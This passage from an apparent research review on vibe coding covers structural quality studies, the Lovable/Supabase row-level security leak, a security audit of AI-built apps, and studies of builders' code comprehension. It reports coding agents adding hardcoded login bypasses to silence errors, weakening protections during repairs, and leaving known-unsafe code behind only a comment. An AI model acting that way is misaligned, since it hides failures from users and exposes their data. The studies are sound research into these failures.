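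Architectural smells are patterns of dependence between parts of a program that tend to make changes harder. A tool counted them in each snapshot, and the most common was the cyclic dependency. For example, if the clinic's calendar code and payment code rely on each other, a programmer cannot safely change either one alone.

Adopting an agent increased the amount of code by 12.8%. The number of smells rose by 1.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell, by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement. If a program with 100 smells grows from 50,000 to 56,400 lines and gains no new ones, the density falls from 2.0 to about 1.8 per thousand lines, although nobody has fixed any of the smells.

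The finding of no decay is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the number of smells runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so smells could have grown almost as fast as the code. The analysis also failed more often on the largest projects, and six months is a short time for structural problems to build up.

More importantly for vibe coding, these were established projects, about six years old and 45,000 lines long on average. People had chosen their databases and main divisions long before agents began working on them. Counting smells also doesn't show whether a program's structure suits its purpose. A booking site with no cyclic dependencies can still store its appointments in the wrong kind of database. Larsen and Moghaddam list new projects, where an agent shapes the architecture from the start, among the most valuable things to study next.

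*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used the same method earlier and reached a more negative result. It compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month after adoption, developers added three to five times as many lines as they would have otherwise, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and the total complexity of the code by about 42%, and both stayed high. The complexity score rises with features that make code hard to follow, such as nested conditions.

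Part of this increase comes from the growth of the code. In a model that accounted for growth, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. The same model suggests that added complexity slows later work, but not enough to explain why the gain in speed vanished, since complexity would have had to rise roughly threefold to cancel it. He et al. suspect that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using the tool.

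The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. He et al. looked mainly at how complicated the code is, and Larsen and Moghaddam at how its parts depend on one another. An agent could write a needlessly complicated function for calculating cancellation fees without adding a new link between the calendar and the payments. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest this explanation but did not test it.

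The projects also differed. The typical Cursor project was under a year and a half old, had three contributors and used TypeScript, Python or JavaScript. The Java projects had more structure for an agent to follow, and most of their adopters used Claude Code, often a later and more capable tool than the Cursor of 2024. With only 74 adopters, the Java study could also have missed a modest effect. The Cursor projects are somewhat more like a vibe-coded application, but most also predated the agent, and neither study recorded whether anyone reviewed the agent's choices.

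### Compared with a person in a hurry

Agents clearly choose databases, login systems and internal structure without instructions. It is much less clear whether their choices are worse than a hurried person's, because none of these studies gave people and agents the same brief and deadline. A freelancer with a weekend to build the clinic's site might also use the first familiar framework and leave no notes.

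The closest comparison for new software is *SlopCodeBench*, in which Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programs to build in stages. The instructions describe only what a program should do, and the agent chooses its structure. At each later stage, the agent gets new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. One task begins with a tool for searching Python files, which must later handle JavaScript and C++, then Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python into every part at the start has to rewrite much of the program, which it could have avoided by keeping the language-specific code separate.

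The researchers measured how far each program's complexity was concentrated in a few overgrown functions. They weighted each function by its number of independent paths times the square root of its length in lines, and defined erosion as the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines weighs 20 × √100 = 200. Ten small functions, each with 4 paths and 25 lines, weigh 4 × √25 = 20 apiece, or 200 together. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 200/400 = 0.5.

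Erosion rose over the stages in 77% of the agents' attempts and averaged 0.68. In 473 Python projects from GitHub, it rose in 53% and averaged 0.34 at the latest version. The 114 hobby projects with few followers among them averaged 0.33, so the gap isn't limited to comparisons with famous, well-funded software. But people had chosen to publish the GitHub projects and had often had years to tidy them. Erosion per step is also hard to compare, because each benchmark stage adds a whole feature, while a single change on GitHub may be tiny. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, averaged 0.49, which suggests that newer models narrow the gap.

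It is also uncertain how much this kind of untidiness affects an agent working on the code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) had agents carry out sequences of 20 requests in existing Python projects. It then compared how well an agent handled the next request after changes written by the project's developers and after changes the agent had written itself, using only changes that had passed hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 96.5% of the time on the developers' code and 95.9% on its own, and the difference was under four percentage points for every model. Undetected mistakes did much more damage. Opus 5.5's success rate fell to 78.1% when three or more earlier requests had failed.

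This is the best evidence against the view that agents leave behind code that nobody can build on. However, these agents had a detailed specification for each request and were extending projects whose main structure came from people, while an agent building a site from a one-sentence prompt has neither.

Recent models can also reconsider an architecture when asked. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) uses the code of Proof, a shared document editor that kept crashing after its launch. The prompt describes the code as "vibecoded". The underlying structural fault was that database records, derived tables, repair routines and the live document could each change what counted as the current text, so documents were duplicated or became inconsistent. Two senior engineers who rewrote the system scored 89 and 96 out of 100. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, and Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, scored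 33.5. Each model had only one scored run, and the follow-up instructions differed, so the exact ranking means little.

Fable's result suggests that a vibe-coded application can be poorly structured even when the model is capable of better. But the prompt called for a redesign from first principles, identified live collaboration as the likely weak spot and came with records of an outage. A clinic owner whose site has not yet crashed has no such records and little reason to request a redesign.

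## Security audits of deployed applications

Security is the clearest example of a requirement that users seldom state and cannot check by trying the software. It is also one of the few such requirements that outsiders can check on real applications, since anyone can send a request to a public website and see what it returns.

### The missing rule in Lovable's sites

Many websites put a server between the visitor and the database. The server checks who is making each request and fetches only the data that person may see. Sites built with Lovable often have no such server. Code in the visitor's browser queries a database service directly, usually Supabase, using a key that is public by design. Visitors can rewrite any of these queries, so only the database itself can block unauthorized requests.

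Row-level security is a database feature that tests a condition, called a policy, on each row of a table before anyone can read or change that row. *CVE-2025–48757*, by Pluto, a company that sells security for AI-built software, gives a typical policy for a table of user profiles, `user_id = auth.uid()`. With this policy, the database returns a row only if the user ID stored in it matches the ID of the logged-in user, so a user who requests every profile gets only their own. If row-level security is off and the table is reachable from outside, the same query returns every user's profile.

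The policy also has to suit the application. A policy that limits users to their own rows would stop the clinic's therapists from reading their patients' notes. A policy that allows access to anyone who has logged in would let every patient read every other patient's notes, even though the feature would be switched on.

Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found the problem on 20 March 2025 while looking at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. By changing one query, he obtained the site's whole table of users, including the email addresses of about 500 people. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that Lovable denied the problem on X, then deleted its posts and temporarily took the site down.

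Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, wrote a script to find out whether other sites had the same flaw. It opened the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase, recorded the requests each page sent to outside services, and changed each request to fetch all the data. In 170 projects, or 10.3%, at least one address returned data without adequate protection. The data included names, phone numbers, payment details, and API keys that a stranger could use to run up charges on the developer's account. The script never logged in or went beyond the home page, so it could have missed other leaks.

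Some sites also let strangers change stored data. When Palmer tested Linkable again in May, it restricted queries from logged-in users but applied no restrictions when he removed the login information from the request. He added a record marked "paid" without paying.

Palmer wrote to Lovable on 21 March. The company confirmed receipt three days later but, he says, never replied to the substance. On 14 April an engineer at the software company Palantir, who had found the same flaw independently, demonstrated it publicly, and Palmer gave Lovable 45 days before he would publish the details. Ten days later, Lovable released a security scan that checked whether a table had a policy but not whether the policy was correct. In late May the flaw received an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known security flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy of the entry published by Spain's national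 cybersecurity institute, gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and records that Lovable disputes the entry because each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application".

The account of the correspondence comes from Palmer, whose employer had an interest in the outcome. The technical finding has better support because the Palantir engineer reached it independently.

It is less certain how far an unstated requirement was the cause. The formal notice from Palmer's side to Lovable and Supabase described policies that might be too weak by default, "unless the user requests such functionality to be enabled". That is consistent with the agent badly filling a gap in the prompt. But nobody has published the prompts behind the 170 projects, so some users may have asked for privacy and not received it.

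Lovable's position gives customers a task that many of them could not have known existed, and its scan could not do the task for them. *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes the flaw as policies that "don't match the business logic". A program can detect a missing policy, but it can check whether an existing one is correct only if someone has specified who should see what. For the clinic, someone would have to write a sentence such as "Only the treating therapist may read a patient's reason for visiting."

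Open databases were still common on Lovable sites in 2026. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports an analysis by the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field, working with the newspaper *Handelsblatt*. The firm found 159,041 Lovable projects in a web archive and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in, and 7,403 of those sent records containing email addresses. Not all of the 24,664 are leaks, since some records, such as a shop's product list, are meant to be public, and some of the email addresses may be public contact details. But the examples include more than 80,000 profiles from one forum and more than 200,000 chat messages. The 7,403 projects are about 21% of those on Supabase, roughly twice Palmer's 10%, but the samples and tests differ too much to show that the problem has grown.

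People who write code by hand also leave database tables open for anyone to read. *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page from Abbi Labs, which sells such monitoring, cites research by the security firm UpGuard on about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, regardless of how they were built. UpGuard asked each site for a table called "users" and found 16,326 databases with publicly readable tables. More than half held personal data.

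Safer defaults can protect users who don't state security requirements. According to Abbi Labs, since 30 October 2026 Supabase no longer makes new tables reachable from outside unless the developer chooses to, though existing tables keep their old settings. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the Israeli firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive company data. Some of these tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting.

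### An audit of 200 applications

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) looked for all kinds of flaws, not just the one kind that Palmer's script looked for, in applications that AI had written almost entirely. To find these applications, they searched GitHub for traces that two tools leave behind, such as the settings folder that Claude Code creates and a tag that names Lovable as a page's author. They found 74,800 projects and dropped those that were very small, very large, barely documented or not applications, which left 38,078. They then kept only the 9,041 projects in which an AI had written the first commit (a saved set of changes), at least 90% of all commits and at least 90% of the lines of code. They call this collection VibeApps.

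Of these, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those were live at a public address. Deng and colleagues drew 200 of the 984 at random and had four AI auditors examine each one. The auditors were Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each run with two different sets of security instructions. From there, the researchers narrowed the results in three steps:

- The auditors' 800 reports listed 11,150 suspected vulnerabilities, many of them the same flaw in different words. After merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI had not introduced, the researchers had 2,125.
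- Another agent traced whether an attacker's input could reach each weak spot and tried to design a harmless probe of the live site. This step left 1,287.
- Two of the researchers reviewed every remaining case and kept 1,186. This second collection is called VibeVulns.

The audit found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the applications and rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities critical or high. The average was about six per application. The most serious concentrations were in broken access control (people can see or change what they should not), injection (a program treats a visitor's input as instructions), and logins.

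With 200 applications, the sampling error on the 91.0% is about four percentage points. An earlier version of the study also audited 200 applications and found almost the same share affected, 90.0%, but it counted 1,471 vulnerabilities and rated 76.7% of them critical or high. That severity figure is 11 points higher than in the revision, so it is less stable than the share of affected applications.

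The sample only roughly represents vibe coding. A marker in a commit shows that an AI wrote the code, but not whether anyone read it. The requirement of at least ten commits probably excluded most applications made with a single prompt. The study also covers only two tools and only people who publish their code. Publishing itself creates some of the flaws counted in the study, since a password in a project file becomes a leak when the project is public.

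The auditing method guards better against false alarms than against missed flaws, because the two researchers reviewed what the agents had reported but did not do their own search of the applications. Claude Code was also both a builder and an auditor, so it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes when building.

More importantly, Deng and colleagues did not audit any human-written applications in the same way. The earlier version compares its results with figures from OWASP, a non-profit that lists the most serious risks to web applications. Broken access control affected 75.5% of the audited applications, while OWASP's figure is 3.74%. This twentyfold difference is weak evidence about AI-written code, because OWASP's figure comes from different tests of different applications. Four AI auditors and a human review would probably find the flaw in far more than 3.74% of applications, whether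 or not AI wrote them.

Research on older coding assistants does not settle whether code written with AI is less secure than code written without it. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) cites one experiment in which developers with an assistant wrote less secure code while believing it was more secure, and another in which GitHub Copilot was not consistently worse than human developers. So although the audit shows that many live applications written by AI are open to attack, it does not show that a hurried freelancer would have built the clinic's owner a safer site.

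### Rules nobody stated and rules the agent dropped

Deng and colleagues also examined how each vulnerability arose. Two of them read the code, its history and its comments, labeled each case, and merged the labels into eight failure modes with three causes. The counts here come from the earlier version, which had 1,471 vulnerabilities.

Memory defects occur when an agent takes on a security obligation and then loses track of it. In one application, the agent wrote the login page before the database had a place to store passwords. It let in anyone who entered a registered email address and left a note to add the password check later, but the note was still there when the site went live.

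Objective defects occur when the agent prioritizes a working result over a safe one. In another application, the login service was failing, so the agent added a second way to log in, with a fixed email address and password written into the code. This removed the visible error but left a login bypass in the application.

Knowledge defects occur when neither the agent nor the user recognises that a security requirement applies. For example, one page displayed data from an outside service without sanitising it. An attacker could hide a script in that data, and the script would run in the browser of anyone who opened the page.

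| What happened | Cause | Share of vulnerabilities | Had the agent recognised the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code breaks a security rule that the request did not mention | Knowledge | 43.9% | No sign of it |
| The design suits a demonstration, with stand-ins for real protection | Objective | 16.1% | Partly |
| A repair weakens or bypasses a protection | Objective | 14.5% | Yes |
| The agent adds a protection in some places but not others | Memory | 12.6% | Yes |
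| The agent postpones a security task and forgets it | Memory | 6.9% | Yes |
| The agent relies on a step by the user, who does not take it | Knowledge | 4.6% | Yes, but the user had not |
| The agent follows an unsafe written instruction | Knowledge | 0.7% | The instruction was itself the fault |
| The protection relies on something that does not exist, such as an invented function | Knowledge | 0.6% | Yes, but the protection does not work |

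The last column is an interpretation, since Deng and colleagues did not sort the eight modes this way. The first row best fits a missing requirement. But most of these rules are general, such as scrambling passwords before storing them, so better models and safer defaults could handle many of them without longer prompts.

In three of the other modes, which together account for 34% of the vulnerabilities, the agent recognised the requirement but failed to meet it, so stating it in the prompt would have added no information. Requiring someone to clear a list of unfinished security tasks before launch might still have caught the missing password check.

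Demonstration designs fall in between. An agent that uses fake encryption has usually recognized that something needs protecting, but has treated the project as a trial. Saying in the prompt that real patients would use the site might have been enough to prevent this.

Written instructions can also cause security flaws. One project's instruction file told the agent to protect an API key by shifting its letters a few places along the alphabet, so that it would be safe to publish. The agent did so, but anyone can reverse the shift and read the key.

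These shares do not measure how often users leave security out of their prompts. The researchers examined finished projects, which rarely preserve the conversation. The code could look the same whether nobody mentioned a protection or the user asked for it and the agent ignored the request.

### Whether stating the requirement is enough

To test remedies, Deng and colleagues returned projects to the point just before a vulnerability appeared and gave Claude Code the same task again. The earlier version of the study describes replaying 15 vulnerabilities this way, five from each of three projects, with one project for each cause. The baseline was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the kind of prompt a non-expert might write, and seven other set-ups each changed one thing. The researchers ran each vulnerability three times under each of the eight set-ups, for 360 runs in total. The table shows how often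 the vulnerability came back.

| Change from the baseline | Memory (of 15 runs) | Objective (of 15 runs) | Knowledge (of 15 runs) | All 45 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| Smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 40% |
| Larger model, Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 33% |
| Security instructions added to the harness | 2 | 3 | 5 | 22% |
| Prompt with expert technical details | 9 | 11 | 5 | 56% |
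| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 4 | 4 | 7 | 33% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 4 | 1 | 3 | 18% |
| Prompt says the code must be ready for production | 2 | 2 | 2 | 13% |

The most effective change was to ask for production-ready code, without naming any security rules. From this request, the agent could tell what the software was for and work out many of the rules itself. The larger model had fewer knowledge defects but took more shortcuts that put function before safety. Adding expert technical details to the prompt made the overall result worse. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the details literally and relied less on its own judgement about security.

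The numbers are small, and each column comes from one project, so a difference between causes may be a difference between projects. Newer models have also replaced all three that the researchers used. The top of the ranking is somewhat more reliable, because the production prompt and the security-hardened harness are again the most effective remedies in the revised version of the study.

In 32% of the runs where a vulnerability came back, the agent had identified the risk. It often left the unsafe code in place and added a warning or recommendation in a comment. That may help a programmer who reads the comment, but the clinic's owner will never see it. The most persistent vulnerability involved an access token, which works like a temporary password for another service. Agents stored it unencrypted in 17 of 24 runs, including all three runs by the larger model. Only the production prompt prevented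 this every time.

None of these prompts listed the protections an application needs. Andročec ran two experiments to test whether listing them helps. In the pilot, Claude Code built six applications twice, once from a neutral description and once from the same description with security requirements added. The applications built without the requirements had 51 confirmed problems, including both critical ones and all 11 of high severity. Those built with the requirements had 24. Andročec tested the sites with scanning programs and by hand, for example by changing the price in an order or requesting another user's records. Only the manual testing revealed the most severe problem. The study is small, with one attempt at each application and a single person judging the results.

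In the larger but less detailed experiment, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), Claude Code and Codex each built 100 applications with a paragraph of requirements and 100 without it, 400 in all. The requirements included strong password storage, safe handling of input, and access rules that let users act only on their own data. Scanning programs reported about 20 problems per application without the paragraph and between 13 and 14 with it. After adjustment for the tool, task complexity, and programming language, the reduction was 35% (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%). High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

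Most of the improvement was in routine settings, such as security headers and cookies, which vary little between applications. The paragraph seemed to help less in the more complex applications, though the difference was uncertain. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit the reported problems, and a scanner cannot determine whether the clinic's receptionist should be allowed to read patients' notes. The 35% is therefore weak evidence about rules specific to one business, such as those a correct row-level security policy must enforce.

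The paragraph also roughly doubled the average number of outside libraries that an application used directly, from about three to more than six. High-severity warnings about known flaws in those libraries and the code they depend on rose from 198 to 344. Across 86 pairs of applications, such warnings per library did not rise, so the increase came from using more libraries rather than from choosing worse ones on average. Some of the added libraries served no purpose. Among 38 pairs whose descriptions involved no users or accounts, 36 applications had a login or session library with the paragraph and 17 without it. The agents had apparently taken requirements about passwords and cookies as instructions to build logins.

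Andročec suggests limiting the requirements to what the application needs and naming the libraries. All the high-severity warnings from libraries that appeared only with the security paragraph traced back to three packages, which have alternatives that do the same jobs. Twelve applications that used only the alternatives had no such warnings, while 67 that used at least one riskier package averaged 5.1 each. The agents chose the packages themselves, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of naming libraries in the prompt.

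The timing of the requirement may also matter. Andročec contrasts his results with those from *SusVibes*, a benchmark in which agents add features to existing projects. The strongest agent produced secure solutions for only 11.8% of the benchmark's 186 tasks, and hints about the likely vulnerability did not help. His explanation is that a security paragraph works best while the agent is still choosing an application's defaults. In an existing project, those choices are already in the code, and someone has to review each change.

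## What builders do, report and understand

How people work with coding agents affects whether somebody thinks to write down a security requirement and whether a user notices a broken rule and can report it. Researchers have studied how people work with these agents by watching recordings, collecting builders' own accounts and testing what builders know about their programs.

### Recorded sessions

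In *Vibe Coding: Programming Through Conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which programmers talked aloud while working on four projects: an animated diagram, new features for a gaming website, a chat program that answers questions about code, and a site that helps international students apply for jobs.

The programmers mixed vague and precise instructions, sometimes in one prompt. The builder of the chat program first asked the model only to "create an API to create conversation", and when the result disappointed, added function names, numbered steps and a sample of the expected output. The programmer working on the gaming site wanted to keep prompts short, but found that the model was less likely to go wrong with longer ones.

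Most of the builders had a clear goal before they started. The builder of the job site had already decided on the main functions, the technologies, the login method and how to charge customers. Ideas still grew during every project. The builder of the chat program discovered only by testing it that users would need a button to stop an answer.

Another video shows how an early guess can persist. The user asked the model to add historical rates to an exchange-rate app but didn't say that they wanted a range of dates. The model built a date picker for a single day, and the user accepted it. When the user later asked explicitly for a date range in a different part of the app, the new code again fetched only one day. Sarkar and Drosos call this "context momentum". It resembles the copying of existing patterns that Zhu and colleagues measured, but the only evidence for the cause here is the user's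 own diagnosis.

For *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (2025), Chou, Jiang and colleagues studied seven recorded building sessions, about 16 hours in all, and 13 videos of people giving their opinions of vibe coding. The seven builders sent 254 prompts, between 10 and 79 each. Two prepared detailed requirements before they began, but six, including one of those two, came up with new requirements after seeing what the model had made. The maker of one opinion video said a perfect plan is unrealistic because there are "so many things that you don't think about" until the AI has to code them.

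This agrees with the case for prototypes, since people learn what they want by looking at a first version. But all seven builders refined that version instead of asking for a different one, even when the opening request was as loose as "Build a modern website UI". Chou and colleagues see this as a sign of design fixation, the tendency to stay close to the first idea one sees. If the first version also determines the database and the login system, the builder spends the rest of the session refining an architecture that nobody has compared with an alternative.

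None of these sessions consisted of a single loose prompt, but both teams looked for long recordings, so this doesn't show that one-prompt building is rare. Sarkar and Drosos preferred videos that followed a project from beginning to end, and some of Chou's team searched only for videos longer than 20 minutes. The recordings suggest that people who want something elaborate keep prompting, and that many of their requirements therefore end up scattered through a chat.

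Builders had trouble keeping track of what they and the model had said in their conversations. One requested a grid of 30 × 30 × 30 tiles and later asked why the 20 × 20 × 20 grid was missing. Another searched old conversations for answers the model had already given. A third complained, "my job is to remind it of the things I've told it before", and started a progress file.

Three of the seven builders never read the code. For two of them, nearly 40% of prompts repeated an earlier request without adding information, which Chou and colleagues call "rolling the dice", compared with usually less than 20% for the others. One of the two, who had no professional training in programming, sent 31 prompts in a row containing only error messages. When two operations interfered with each other because of their timing, this person told the model to add delays, whereas a programmer would probably have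 made one operation wait for the other to finish.

People may behave differently when they have an audience. One streamer announced that he would accept every change unread because that was what vibe coding meant. Everyone in Sarkar and Drosos's sample also had programming experience, and both studies cover the tools of 2025. Current agents would probably fix many of those errors without 31 prompts, but the user would still have to tell them that the app needed a range of dates.

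### Why a count of reports is not an effect size

Siddeeq and colleagues conducted a much broader review of 266 sources, 146 of which deal directly with vibe coding as a practice. Only 58 of those 146 are empirical studies or evaluations of tools. The other 88 are mostly experience reports and opinion pieces, along with conceptual papers and summaries of other people's work.

Most of the comparable sources report that vibe coding makes people more productive in the short term and raises maintenance costs in the long term. The reviewers rate the evidence for both findings "Weak" because the sources disagree, not because there are too few of them. Under their rule, a finding is contested if at least one empirical source of adequate quality reports a gain and at least one reports a loss, however many are on each side. A contested finding can't rate higher than Weak. Of the review's nine findings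 about outcomes, six are Weak, three are Moderate and none is Strong.

The labels also involve judgement. Before the two reviewers settled their differences, they had what they call moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.47) on whether a source reported a gain, a loss or something else.

Productivity comes up in 109 of the 159 sources that count towards the outcome findings, though 22 of those 109 only assert something about it. This count does not measure the size of any benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine studies find people 2% faster with an agent and a tenth finds them 40% slower. Nine of the ten studies favour the agent, but the average across all ten is a 2.2% slowdown. Counting also gives an hour-long exercise the same weight as a year of work on a real product. Siddeeq and colleagues did not attempt a proper average, which would need studies that measured the same outcome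 on similar tasks, weighted by their precision.

The same caution applies to the percentages in *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), a review of 101 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources. The review extracted 518 passages about what people did or thought and sorted them by topic. Speed was the motive in 62% of the 140 passages about motives. Of the 114 passages about code quality, 68% described the code as fast to produce but flawed, and 3% as clean and well made. Of the 132 passages about checking the code, 36% described skipping tests and reviews, 29% manual testing or editing, 18% trusting the code without checking it, and 10% leaving the checks to the AI.

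These figures are shares of passages rather than people, and one blogger can supply several passages. Fawzy and colleagues also looked for accounts with features such as "minimal or no testing", and left out experienced developers who reviewed the code critically and did not skip their checks. This selection partly explains the high rate of skipped checks. The review is better evidence that some people knowingly accept flawed code in exchange for speed than of how many do.

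### Testing what builders know about their own code

Experiments avoid some of these problems because they give people the same tasks and then test them. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to solve small programming tasks in Java. Each participant wrote one program alone and one with the help of a chat model, and read only the description of a third. The programs had to pass a set of tests. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, for example by swapping a plus for a minus, and asked participants to find them.

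| Whose code | Planted errors found | Time spent searching | Seconds per error found, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 |
| Produced with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 |

Participants spent about 20% less time looking for errors in code they had written themselves than in code they had produced with the model, and they found about 11% more of the errors (a difference of 8.5 percentage points). The last column, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, shows that they needed about 22% less time per error in their own code (95% confidence interval about 1% to 38%). This difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

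The 20% refers only to the search for errors. With the model, people wrote the program in 14 and a half minutes on average, compared with almost 25 without it. On these tasks, they saved about ten minutes of writing and lost half a minute of searching. This comparison leaves out the errors they missed, and in a program that real people use, a missed error can do far more harm than the loss of a few minutes.

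Memory explained part of the difference. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code, and 34% of those they found in the model's code, because they remembered the original. The test took place in the same session, so it can't show how much of this advantage would remain after six months.

The tasks were also much smaller than building an application, since each required only a single method, a short named piece of code that does one job. Participants used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, through a chat window with its reasoning mode off. They had to paste its code into the program and often correct it, which probably taught them something. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, participants who kept more of the model's lines and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error. That fits the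 idea that people who delegate more understand less, but participants chose how much to delegate.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to vibe coding by testing an agent. In the study, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that could explain syntax and show a few generic lines of code, so they had to write the game themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The agent group met more of the game's requirements and finished sooner.

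The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, which they could no longer see apart from short extracts in some questions.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these elements and functions are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% | below 0.001 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
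| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.92 |

Guessing would give 50% in the second row, so agent users could hardly recognise their own program. That is perhaps unsurprising, since they didn't write the code. The gap on the purpose of the code is more worrying, and at 0.83 standard deviations it is large by the usual conventions.

In the last row, agent users were about as good as the others at predicting what a change would do to the game. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves. If the second explanation is right, the agent users lost knowledge of the code but kept much of their knowledge of the product.

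A second task tested whether the lost knowledge mattered. Everyone had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way of winning, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, which the researchers attribute to two effects that cancelled out. Starting from a more complete game raised the agent users' scores by about 18 points out of 100, and understanding it less lowered them by about 20. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the test results, because the researchers could randomly assign only the tools, and students who understood their code better may also have been more careful or more motivated.

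Scores also varied with how the agent users accepted changes. The seven who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who at some point let changes through by sending another prompt averaged 62%. But the first group had also done better on a quiz before the experiment, and both groups were very small.

In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, summarised by Oertel and colleagues, 52 developers worked with a Python library that was new to them. Those with AI assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had delegated the writing of code. This experiment concerned learning a skill that programmers could use elsewhere, whereas Balepur and colleagues tested knowledge of one particular program. Oertel and colleagues also describe two smaller studies. In one, with 15 people, GitHub Copilot improved performance in an existing project but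 not comprehension. The other, with 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension with or without AI. Samples that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

### Understanding lost, and understanding put off

Practitioners have described the same loss in their own work. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources about it, mostly articles by individual developers. The writers report that the loss stays hidden while tests pass and features ship, until somebody has to change the program or deal with a failure. One contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who knows the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Others say they avoid parts of a system that they no longer trust.

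Several writers focus on the loss of design reasons. One points out that a departing engineer leaves behind notes, messages and former colleagues who remember things, while the knowledge in an agent's session is "simply gone" when the session ends. Another similarly writes that the codebase remains after the justification for it is lost.

These accounts help explain how the harm happens, but they can't show how common it is. Tavantzis and colleagues searched for terms such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", so they were unlikely to find developers who had noticed no problem. Storey, whose theory of cognitive and intent debt inspired many of the articles, is a co-author of the review. The team left out sources that only restated her position, and they deliberately give no frequencies.

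Some people deliberately put off understanding generated code. Oertel and colleagues interviewed 33 people, one of whom said of a generated solution, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Eleven were more comfortable delegating work that was simple, easy to check or not critical, and in such cases people were also more willing to understand less of the result. Seven avoided using models to write code for hobby projects or while learning something new, because they wanted to stay in control or to learn. This is nearly the opposite of Karpathy's recommendation to use vibe coding for weekend projects.

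Writers in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues make a similar distinction for professional work. They argue that shallow understanding is enough for short-lived prototypes, but that a person should understand the code that handles logins, payments, data deletion and database changes. That seems a sensible way to ration attention, but it requires someone who can tell which code does what and who notices when a prototype has become a product.

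The strictest remedy in the review is never to release code that one can't explain. In one version, the agent quizzes the developer and refuses to save the change until the answers are good enough. A professional team could follow this rule, but it would prevent the clinic's owner from releasing anything.

Even people who build coding agents have trouble keeping up, because agents add code faster than developers can understand and review it. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 of these builders at 12 organisations and surveyed 80 more. They describe an emerging response that they call regenerative software. A team keeps the specifications, the tests and whatever else it needs to rebuild the program and check the result, instead of trying to understand all the code. Somebody still has to know whether the specification is right, but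 it is much shorter than the code and a non-programmer may be able to read it.

### People who could not have built anything otherwise

Handwritten code is the wrong comparison for many builders. Fawzy and colleagues collected 140 passages about motives, and 20 of them concerned access for people who can't program. The sources include analysts and policy staff who made automations and public forms without waiting for an IT department. In one of Sarkar and Drosos's videos, the creator wanted an animated diagram but didn't feel able to make one alone, and was satisfied with a result "80% of the way" there. Some of the Lovable users who answered the company's survey were already earning money from their projects.

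Instead of using an agent, the clinic's owner could keep a paper diary, use a commercial booking service or hire a freelancer to write the site. She would not understand the freelancer's code either. Oertel and colleagues' participants did much better with code they had produced with the model than with code they had never seen, which suggests that people learn something by prompting and judging the results. Their participants could all program, though, and an owner who never opens a file would learn less. By not hiring the freelancer, she mainly gives up having someone to call who understands the site.

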